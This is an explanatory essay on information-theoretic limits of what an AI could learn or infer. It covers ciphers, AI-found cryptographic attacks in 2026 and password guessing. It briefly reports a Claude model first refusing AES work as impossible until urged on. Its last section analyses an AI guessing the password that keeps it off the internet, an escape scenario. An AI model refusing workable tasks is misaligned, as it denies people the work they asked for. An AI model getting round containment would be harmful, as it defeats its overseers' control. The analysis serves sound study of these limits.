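Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines a secret code as having *perfect secrecy* if an intercepted ciphertext leaves the probability of every possible message unchanged. The mutual information between message and ciphertext is then zero, so by the data processing inequality no amount of thought about the ciphertext can reveal anything about the message.

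A cipher called the one-time pad achieves this. The sender and receiver share a random string of letters called the key. To encrypt, the sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. The receiver subtracts the key to recover the message. With the key KVBQD, for example, the message NORTH becomes XJSJK.

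Someone who intercepts XJSJK can try every key, but that doesn't help:

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| KVBQD | NORTH |
| FVYQD | SOUTH |
| IFSHG | PEACE |
| XUDYG | APPLE |

For every five-letter word, exactly one key decrypts the ciphertext XJSJK to that word, and all 26⁵ = 11,881,376 keys are equally likely. The ciphertext is therefore equally probable whatever the message was, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. A spy who thought before the interception that the message was 70 percent likely to be NORTH and 30 percent likely to be SOUTH should still think so afterwards.

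This kind of secrecy, called *information-theoretic security*, holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the attacker's data do not determine the secret. Most everyday ciphers rely instead on the amount of computation needed to break them.

The proof requires a key that is random, as long as the message, and never reused. If the sender picks an English word as the key, the spy can rule out SOUTH, because the key that would produce it, FVYQD, is not a word. If the key is too short, there are fewer keys than possible messages. With 1,000 keys, a ciphertext can decrypt to at most 1,000 of the 11.9 million five-letter strings, so the spy can rule out the others.

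Reusing a key does even more damage. Subtracting one ciphertext from another made with the same key cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. Each letter of that difference can carry up to 4.7 bits, while two ordinary English texts together have only about 3 bits of uncertainty per letter, so for long enough texts the difference will usually determine both messages.

Perfect secrecy also limits only what the ciphertext adds to what a mind already knows about the message. XJSJK still shows that somebody sent five letters, and a mind that knows the sender's habits might guess NORTH without seeing the ciphertext.

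### How 28 letters can be enough

When a sender keeps reusing a short key, the evidence builds up quickly. Shannon's *unicity distance* is the approximate length of ciphertext at which only one sensible decryption remains.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. It has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so a random key has an entropy of log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits. A letter chosen at random carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the *redundancy* of English.

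Because of this redundancy, very few strings of letters make sense. In Shannon's simplified model, a wrong key turns a ciphertext of N letters into readable English with a probability of about 2 to the power of −3.2N. Multiplying by the number of keys gives the expected number of wrong keys that still produce something readable:

$$2^{\,88.4 \,-\, 3.2N}$$

| Letters of ciphertext | Expected number of wrong keys that fit |
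|---|---|
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 22 million |
| 28 | 0.4 |
| 40 | about 10⁻¹² |

The number falls to one when N is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. "The train leaves at noon on Friday" has 28 letters, so in this model one short sentence is enough to pick out the right key from 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys.

The model is rough. It assumes, among other things, that all meaningful texts of a given length are equally likely, which Pommerening notes in *Unicity Distance* is clearly false for short texts. A spy can also read a message without learning the full key. The train sentence uses only 14 different letters, so its ciphertext doesn't show how the cipher replaces the other 12. Those can be arranged in 12 factorial ways, so about 479 million keys decrypt the ciphertext to the same sentence.

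Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, tested how much ciphertext a codebreaker needs to determine the message itself. A substitution cipher hides which letters a message contains but not where letters repeat, so the ciphertext for EYE could also stand for DID but not for TOO. Lin took every passage of a given length from six novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby Dick*, and counted how many had a unique pattern of repeats. At 18 letters, 99.2 percent of the 2.77 million distinct passages had one. A codebreaker who knew the message came from one of these books could therefore almost always identify it from 18 letters, ten fewer than the classical estimate.

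The list of six books made this easier, since a real message could be any sentence in English. But Lin also generated random text from public tables of how often short sequences of letters occur in English, and the proportion of unique patterns again passed 99 percent at 18 letters. The result may therefore reflect English in general more than these particular novels. However, 0.79 percent of the real passages remained ambiguous, compared with 0.40 percent in the best of these random-text models.

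By these numbers, a small amount of evidence can be enough to determine a secret. Picking out one person from a world population of eight billion takes about 33 bits, less than half the entropy of the substitution key. By the same formula, 40 letters of encrypted English are enough in principle to determine a 128-bit key, although finding it may take more computation than anyone has. The one-time pad is an exception because its key grows by 4.7 bits with every letter, while the redundancy grows by only 3.2 bits.

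### What the theorems assume

All these results assume a probability model of how the secret and the evidence arise, and they are only as reliable as that model. The mind's own beliefs matter less, because the proof of the guessing bound covers every possible rule for turning evidence into guesses. A mind with false beliefs may do worse than the bound but cannot do better on average. The computer scientist Catuscia Palamidessi and colleagues have proposed a measure of leaks that accounts for an attacker's beliefs, including inaccurate ones.

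A mistake by the person keeping the secret is more dangerous. Suppose a program produces 60-bit keys that look random, but calculates each one from the time of day in seconds. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so the key has at most 16.4 bits of entropy. A mind that knows how the program works could usually determine the other 40 bits from 20 leaked ones. The theorem still holds, but the owner was wrong to assume that the chance of guessing the key was 2⁻⁶⁰.

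The theorems also assume that the evidence is fixed. In the data processing inequality, Y stands for all the evidence the mind has, and Z is something it computes from Y. A new observation isn't computed from Y, so the inequality doesn't limit how much the observation can add. For example, a mind that can't work out by thought alone how the coin in the sealed room landed can still find out by opening the door.

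Intelligence can greatly affect how fast a mind collects evidence. Suppose someone thinks of a whole number from one to a million and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Asking "Is it 7?" yields about 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly no. Asking whether the number is above 500,000 yields a full bit, and a player who keeps halving the range will know the number after at most 20 questions. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* compares attackers who can choose each question based on earlier answers with those who can't, and shows how to compute an optimal strategy by working backwards from the last question.

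A mind that can act may not need to ask for a secret. If it can persuade someone to choose a particular number as their secret, it will know the secret without any leak, because the secret depends on what the mind did.

So the number of answers a dangerous system can get matters a great deal, and so does who chooses the questions. If a secret is 60 random bits, a system that gets 20 yes-or-no answers has at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of guessing it on the first try, however well it chooses its questions. With 60 answers, it can ask for each bit in turn and learn the whole secret.

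## What can be found by computation alone, from theorems to secret keys?

By the data processing inequality, thinking adds no information, but it can produce skill. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human from the rules alone, without any human games. A neural network proposed moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure improved the proposals by looking several moves ahead. The program played itself repeatedly, adjusting the network to match the improved moves and the final results.

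In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat the source of a trained chess network's knowledge as a puzzle for information theory. The rules of chess and the training procedure both have short descriptions, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

The answer depends on whose uncertainty the theorem measures. The rules of chess fix the best move in every position, so a logically omniscient reasoner who knows the rules has no uncertainty about it. For that reasoner the entropy is zero both before and after training, and the data processing inequality holds trivially. But no real player can follow the rules through roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so real players are uncertain about the best move. AlphaZero reduced that uncertainty by using thousands of hours of processor time. It could not have learned its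 next opponent's preferred opening this way, because the rules do not determine it.

### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information for observers who can't compute everything. Such an observer describes some data X in two parts. One part is a program P that assigns a probability to each possible version of the data, and the other is the list of extra bits needed to pick out the actual version. Among all the programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that makes the total shortest on average:

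$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of P* in bits is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that this observer can learn. The average number of extra bits is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random. Both depend on T, so a fast computer can find structure in data that look random to a slow one.

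Time-bounded entropy can be far higher than ordinary entropy, as a pseudorandom generator shows. Suppose a program stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But if the generator is secure, no observer with a realistic time limit can tell the output from a million coin tosses, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The output has almost no epiplexity, because the observer finds no pattern to learn.

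The researchers also measured both quantities in an experiment with cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule gives every cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells and applied a rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule.

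| Rule | A cell's new value | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | The model soon predicted almost perfectly. Both measures were low. |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | The model made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum, with no measurable epiplexity. |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | The model kept improving slowly. Epiplexity was high. |

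Under all three rules, the first row determines the last, so the last row has zero ordinary entropy once the first is known. Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps shift the pattern 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and a model can learn to recognise them. In another test on rule 54, the researchers let a model work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, this model did worse than one that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain threshold of computing power, it suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because it had learned to apply the rule repeatedly.

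Much of AlphaZero's knowledge looks like those travelling patterns. A player who could search the whole game would not need to know that a rook is worth more than a knight. The estimates of epiplexity are rough. One of the researchers' two methods typically gives a figure several times as large as the other, but the two mostly agree on which data have more.

### Proofs without new observations

Mathematicians have always gained knowledge this way, and in 2026 AI systems used it to resolve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. By July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Google's Gemini had resolved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT had resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5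 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed.

AI-assisted proofs of larger results followed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) lists the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP, and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing, and VP ≠ VNP implies that some polynomials cannot be calculated in a small number of steps.

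None of these results needed a new measurement. The systems had learned from a great deal of human mathematics where to look and which methods had worked before. But no text contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which followed from the axioms before anyone wrote about it. These results are evidence against the claim that an AI system can know only what is in its training data.

A computer can also check a proof without new observations. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to turn the theorem's known proof into a form that the proof-checking language Lean accepts. This took 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and specialists needed months to verify it.

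### Questions that no program can answer

More computing power would not settle every mathematical question. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping for ever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will loop. H would be wrong about D in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

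Like H, a superintelligence running on a computer would presumably give a wrong answer, or none, for some programs. It could still work out whether a great many programs ever stop, including many that baffle people, and it could always find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour.

The theorem also shows that a fact can be settled without being derivable. A program could work through every proof from the standard axioms of set theory, in order, and stop if it found a contradiction. Its code settles whether it ever stops. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that those axioms cannot prove this. A mind that watched the program for a billion years would know only that it hadn't stopped yet. It could adopt stronger axioms that imply the answer, but then it would have the same problem with a program that searches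 for contradictions in those.

In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit on finding patterns. Most long strings of digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Among strings of a million bits, fewer than one in a million can be printed by a program even 20 bits shorter than the string. Yet for almost all the others, no mathematician will ever prove that such a program does not exist.

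To see why, suppose some axioms did prove that no program shorter than a million bits prints a particular string. A short program could then search all the proofs from those axioms for the first one of this kind and print the string it mentions. The program would need only the axioms, the search routine and the number one million, which might take a few thousand bits. It would therefore be shorter than a million bits and still print the string, contradicting the proof. So sound axioms never yield such a proof. Finzi and colleagues put the usual limit on the program length in such proofs at a few thousand bits.

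A superintelligence that tossed a coin a million times could be almost certain that the results had no hidden pattern, but it could not prove this about the particular list it got. For the same reason, it could not in general prove that it had found the shortest explanation of complicated data.

### A public key gives its secret away

Cryptography depends on facts that can be derived, but only with a great deal of computation. Finzi and colleagues showed this difficulty on a small scale in another experiment. They applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells, hid the first few cells of each starting row, and trained a model to predict the final row from the rest. The model eventually predicted as well as anyone could without the hidden cells, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with their number, as would happen if it tried every possible combination of values for them. Each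 extra hidden cell doubles the number of combinations. A 128-bit key is like 128 hidden cells for an attacker who has a message and its encrypted version.

In *public-key cryptography*, the owner of a secret publishes information that completely determines it. The best-known system, RSA, starts with two secret prime numbers. With the toy primes 61 and 53, the owner publishes their product, 3233, and another number, such as 17. Anyone can use the published numbers to encrypt a message, but the owner decrypts it with a private number, 2753. To calculate this number, the owner multiplies 61 − 1 by 53 − 1 to get 3120, then finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120.

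Anyone who factors the 3233 in an RSA public key into 61 and 53 can calculate the private key. The private key therefore has zero entropy once the public key is known, and a mind with unlimited computing power could work it out. The owner relies on *computational security*, which lasts only as long as finding the secret takes too much computation. RSA keys in everyday use have a product of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and nobody has published a way to factor one with existing computers. A one-time pad is different because the ciphertext doesn't determine the message.

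### The energy needed to try every key

Physics sets a price on some kinds of computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of memory must release a minimum amount of heat,

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Suppose a machine counts through every possible 128-bit key and erases only one bit for each. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the minimum is

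$$3.4 \times 10^{38} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \approx 10^{18} \text{ joules}$$

The world generates that much electricity in about three days, so Landauer's limit alone would not protect a 128-bit key from a civilisation with near-perfect computers. Real machines use far more energy than the limit requires, and they have to test each key as well as count it. In 2025 all the world's Bitcoin miners computed roughly 10²¹ hashes a second. If they could test keys at that rate, they would need about 11 billion years to try all 2¹²⁸.

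For 256-bit keys, the minimum energy is 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, about as much as nearly two billion Suns would yield if turned entirely into energy. Running the computer at the temperature of deep space would reduce the minimum by a factor of about 100, to some 17 million Suns.

Landauer's limit, however, applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping its intermediate results and then running the steps backwards to clear them. Such a machine, called a reversible computer, has no fixed minimum energy per step, although in practice it wastes more energy the faster it runs. It would still have to take every step, so a trillion reversible processors, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 million years to test every 128-bit key and 4 × 10⁴⁵ years to test every 256-bit key.

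A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need fewer steps. It could find a 128-bit key in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion steps a second. A 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better if it can only test candidate keys.

That condition matters because a real cipher is a published mathematical procedure that an attacker can study. All these figures apply to one method, and they don't limit a mind that finds a shortcut.

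### How the barrier moved in 2026

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message. It was a candidate in a competition that the US standards agency, NIST, held to find signatures that could resist quantum computers. Its security depended on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover the private key, an attacker had to find a hidden transformation between two of these grids. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that this problem would be much easier for an attacker who knew of a certain kind of extra symmetry, but it was still an open question whether HAWK's lattice had a usable one.

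Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a faster way to recover secret keys in the HAWK cryptographic scheme. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice about project management. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the designers had offered HAWK-256 as a target for codebreakers and proposed only the larger HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for real use. Attacks on those are still impractical, but restoring their intended security would mean doubling the size of the keys, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

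The symmetry had been implicit in HAWK's public description. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it, and one of the AI agents working on the problem had dismissed the idea before another made it work.

The same model had less success with AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES with 128-bit keys scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, about 6 × 10³² bytes, so the attack is limited by evidence as well as computation. The model did far better against LEA, a less studied cipher. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁸⁶ units of work, and the model's attack runs in under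 an hour on a desktop computer.

Anthropic reports that the model at first refused to work on AES because it considered any improvement impossible. It found the main idea after three days of computation and a few prompts to aim higher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

#### Faster growth and larger computers

A more general assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, was refuted in October. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and asks whether any set of answers meets them all. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, better methods could reduce this only to something like 2 to the power of a fixed fraction of n. An OpenAI system found a method that, for large enough n, is faster than this for any fixed fraction. Lance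 Fortnow describes the machine-checked proof that came with it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, built around an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input.

The refutation did not make 3-SAT easy. A running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still be too long to be practical. The refutation also concerns only how the time grows as n increases without limit, so it doesn't give the time needed to find a particular 128-bit key.

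Some attacks on lattices have similarly modest growth rates. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives a method for schemes that resemble ML-KEM, a NIST standard that browsers and messaging apps already use to agree on keys. Its running time is about

$$2^{\,n/(2 \ln \ln n)}$$

where n measures the size of the problem and the exponent leaves out a correction that vanishes for very large n. The improvement over an ordinary exponential comes from ln ln n, which rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 as n goes from a thousand to a million.

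For RSA, the progress came from using known algorithms on a larger scale. RSA-260 and RSA-896 are numbers from an old public challenge, with 260 and 270 decimal digits, and both were still unfactored when 2026 began. PostQuantum.com's headline gives the gap between the two successes as 16 days. The standard estimate of the work that the best published method, the number field sieve, needs to factor a large number N is

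$$\exp\left( \left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3} (\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln \ln N)^{2/3} \right)$$

By this formula, factoring RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Factoring RSA-2048 takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. The records therefore show that people can now organise very large computations faster, but are hardly any closer to factoring RSA-2048.

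#### The lattice paper of 30 November

The result that attracted the most attention is in a paper whose title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices*. Anthropic published it on 30 November with three other papers on lattices, all based on the work of an internal Claude model. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the main claims come with a formal version in Lean.

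ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA use *structured* lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps the keys small. The paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. Write n for the size of each structured block and k for the number of blocks, known as the rank. If k stays fixed while n grows, the running time is

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

which grows much more slowly than any exponential. Cryptographers call such a time quasi-polynomial.

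An attack whose running time grows more slowly is faster only above a certain input size, which depends on the constant hidden in the big-O notation. The table compares an exponential attack with a quasi-polynomial one, using a made-up constant of 20 for the latter.

| Size n | Exponential attack, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial attack, n to the power of 20 log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
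| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use n = 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still infeasible. Stronger versions of the standards add blocks but keep n at 256, and the number of operations the attack needs rises steeply with the number of blocks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to do nothing for now.

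The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson was more alarmed at first. Before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that these structured problems could no longer be said to be hard for quantum computers. He had long wondered why the standards didn't use unstructured lattices and accept larger keys. Once the paper was out, he added that the computation required is exponential in a power of the rank. Tsai (2026) reproduces this update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. How much the attack matters may depend on whether someone can remove this exponential dependence, and CIRG expects improvements in the near future.

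According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the other three papers made the company more confident that these lattices are secure. CIRG also counts this as meaningful evidence of their security.

An earlier claim had gone further. In August, *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reported on a proposed fast algorithm and then on its refutation. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed that the algorithm discards most of the data it would need after an early step, so no change to the later steps could make up for the lost information.

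### The rumour about RSA-2048

Before the lattice paper came out, many people believed that an AI company had broken RSA. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), researchers had learned of the new result after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, but the details were not public. On 24 November Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method and didn't know how much to believe them. He later struck the comment out. On 28 November the app developer Franz Bruckhoff posted that he had heard rumours of a laboratory cracking 2,048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

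The laboratories said nothing in public until the paper appeared two days later. The paper was about lattices and did not affect RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public.

The rumour was false, but nobody could have refuted it with a theorem, because no one has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly. AI systems had settled so many old problems over the past year that it was reasonable to worry about a fast factoring algorithm.

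Michael DeBono did uncover one secret that weekend, the paper's title. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew the title, had posted a *hash* of it so that he could later prove he had known. A hash is a short string that anyone can calculate from the title but that is extremely hard to turn back into it. DeBono used Gemini and Claude Fable to generate plausible titles until one produced the same hash. He didn't need a flaw in the hash function, because the title was made of ordinary technical terms on a subject that people had already begun to guess, which left few enough candidates to try.

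### Which protections would survive any algorithm?

Any guarantee of computational security depends on P and NP being different classes of problems, which nobody has proved. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly.

If every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, and the proof supplied a practical algorithm, every cipher with a short key would fail. An attacker who had some messages and their encrypted versions could use the algorithm to find out whether any key beginning with 0 connects them. That would reveal the first bit of the key, and repeating the process for each bit would reveal a 128-bit key in 128 steps. The attacker could break RSA by finding the prime factors of the public number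 in the same way.

A proof that such ciphers can never be broken quickly would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has yet done. The security of RSA, ML-KEM, AES and the hash functions that protect stored passwords therefore rests on assumptions. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard, while a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find. The proof of VP ≠ VNP settles a related question in algebra, but nobody knows how to use it to resolve P versus NP.

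The main evidence for these assumptions is that capable people have tried to break the ciphers and failed. AI systems have now failed too, which adds some evidence because the same systems found weaknesses elsewhere. But these failures are only weak evidence that a much more capable system would also fail. Anthropic points out that in about a year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. AES has survived more scrutiny than HAWK had, so breaking it would be more surprising, but no one can give a reliable probability that a superintelligence would fail to do so.

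Some protections, such as the one-time pad and *secret sharing*, don't depend on any of this. Secret sharing splits a secret so that each part reveals nothing alone. To share the digit 7 between two people, the owner gives one a random digit, such as 9, and the other an 8, because 9 + 8 = 17 ends in 7. To someone who steals only the 9, all ten digits are still equally likely to be the secret. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter showed around 1980 that two people who share a random key can also detect forged messages, with a small chance of error that no amount of computing power can increase.

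These methods are inconvenient because people have to exchange random keys or shares privately in advance. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely, but it cannot offer the same guarantee, because an attacker with unlimited computing power can always work out the secret key from the public key. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to solve all of them.

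Switching to a new cipher protects only messages sent after the switch, because an attacker can store encrypted traffic now and wait for a better algorithm or a quantum computer. This is one reason US agencies must have quantum-resistant key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030, a deadline reported in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A diplomatic cable copied in 2026 that must stay secret until 2076 is safe only if no person or AI finds a practical way to break its cipher in those fifty years.

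## Could a superintelligence guess a password it has never seen?

Encryption keys are normally random, but most people make up their own passwords, so a mind that knows something about a person may be able to guess theirs. titotal, the physicist who criticised the falling-apple claim, explored this with a thought experiment in a later essay. An employee of an AI company spends a week chatting with the company's newest AI. The employee has also set the password, at most ten characters long, that keeps the AI off the internet. titotal asks whether the AI could guess the password on its first try, given a month of computing time and only the chat log.

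titotal thinks not, although he grants that a correct guess would break no law of physics. He puts the number of possible passwords made of letters and digits at roughly 10¹⁴, which is too low. Ten characters give 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, passwords if capitals don't count, and 62¹⁰, or about 8.4 × 10¹⁷, if they do. Shorter passwords add less than 3 percent to either figure. One of his own examples, "Visthebest1", has a capital letter, so the larger count is the relevant one. (It also has eleven characters, one more than he allows.)

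### Reading a password from a conversation

In titotal's account, the program first gives every possible password a prior probability, perhaps based on databases of leaked passwords. "Visthebest1" gets a much higher probability than "zbnw3n322". The program then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as it learns more. If it learns that the employee is a native English speaker, passwords containing English words become more probable and those containing Polish words less so.

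The next step, learning from the employee's replies, is harder. Suppose the program announces that it is committed to preserving the lives of all sentient creatures with flesh, and the employee answers that this is a creepy way to phrase it. To learn about the password from that answer, the program has to work out how likely the employee would be to type it for each possible password. It has no copy of the employee's brain to test. Even in a crude model with 100 billion neurons that are each on or off, where only 1 percent can differ from a known template, there are 2 to the power of a billion possible brains. The answer also depended on things outside the brain, such as whether the boss had been shouting or a car alarm had gone off in the night. titotal expects the program to make good guesses about the employee's age, education and native language, with rapidly diminishing returns after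 that.

The count of possible brains is the weaker part of this argument. A language model can identify a writer's native language without listing possible brains, because it has learned from examples how wording varies with native language. It could learn how wording relates to passwords in the same way, if it had enough examples of writing paired with the writer's password.

But the employee's answers may reveal very little about the password. Suppose that people with one particular password are 10 percent more likely than everyone else to call the program's remark creepy. The employee's answer then raises the odds on that password by 10 percent. To get from odds of one in a million to even odds, the program would need about 145 independent clues of that strength, all favouring the same password. A week of chat could contain hundreds of remarks, but many would reveal the same few traits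 again.

### One guess or many

The best strategy for any guesser is to try the most probable password first, then the second most probable, and so on. With *m* guesses, the chance of success is

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m$$

where p₁ is the posterior probability of the likeliest password, p₂ that of the next, and so on.

If a machine picked the ten characters at random, the chat log contains no information about them and every term in this sum is equal. A superintelligence then has one chance in 8.4 × 10¹⁷ with its first guess, and one in 8.4 × 10¹⁵ with a hundred guesses.

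People choose much less evenly. Hackers stole the passwords of about 32 million RockYou accounts in 2009, and nearly 1 percent of them were "123456". People choose four-digit PINs unevenly too. In *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character*, Zou, Wang and Duan (2026) trained a model on half of 204,432 PINs that users of an iPhone app had chosen, and tested it on the other half. With ten guesses per PIN, the model guessed 14 percent of them correctly, though it knew nothing about the people who chose them. Ten guesses would find only 0.1 percent of random PINs.

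The number of guesses an attacker gets depends on the system. The current US standard, in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, allows at most 100 consecutive failures before a system must disable the password. Commercial websites can allow more. Zou, Wang and Duan cite a survey of ten leading sites in which Amazon had the strictest lockout policy and allowed 3,600 guesses a month.

A guesser can also get round the limit by trying many accounts. If a first guess has a 1 percent chance of being right, one guess at each of 100 people's accounts will succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. A reader of titotal's essay said he had tried to guess a password about ten times in his life and had twice been right first time. He conceded that these cases were not typical and that most important passwords might be beyond a superintelligence, but he was unsure whether all of them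 would be.

Stealing a password's stored hash removes the limit, because the thief can test guesses in private. It also turns a random password into a derivable fact, since the hash almost certainly matches only one of the candidates. At 100 billion guesses a second, a machine would need about 97 days to try all 8.4 × 10¹⁷ passwords, and it would have a 31 percent chance of finding the right one within titotal's month. NIST therefore requires websites to use hashing methods that make each guess take more computation. A method 10,000 times slower would increase the 97 days to about 2,700 years.

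### Guessing with personal data

No published test matches titotal's conditions, but several come close enough to suggest what a guesser could do with personal facts. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) further trained general-purpose models such as Llama and Qwen on leaked passwords. In one version of the system, PassLLM, the model also receives personal data about the account's owner. The 2026 study by Zou, Wang and Duan used a smaller, purpose-built network and measured what happens when an attacker also knows the password's length and one of its characters, or has a password the same person used elsewhere.

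| What the guesser knows | Guesses | Passwords found |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data (Zou, An and Wang) | 100 | 13 to 32 percent |
| Personal data, the length and one character (Zou, Wang and Duan) | 10 | 7 to 29 percent |
| A password from another site, the length and one character (Zou, Wang and Duan) | 10 | 33 to 73 percent |

The ranges cover different leaked datasets. Learning the length and one character roughly doubles the success rate within ten guesses, so the rate for an attacker with only personal data must be about 3 to 15 percent. The rate for a single guess would be lower, but a first guess at a carelessly chosen password could easily have a one in a hundred chance of being right, compared with one in 10¹⁷.

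These figures probably overstate how well the program in titotal's story would do. The guessers had names, birthdays, usernames and email addresses, and a chat about work might reveal only some of those. Several of the leaks are more than ten years old. PassLLM's result is for what its designers call common users, and someone choosing a password to lock an advanced AI would presumably take more care. But a superintelligence would guess better than any of these models.

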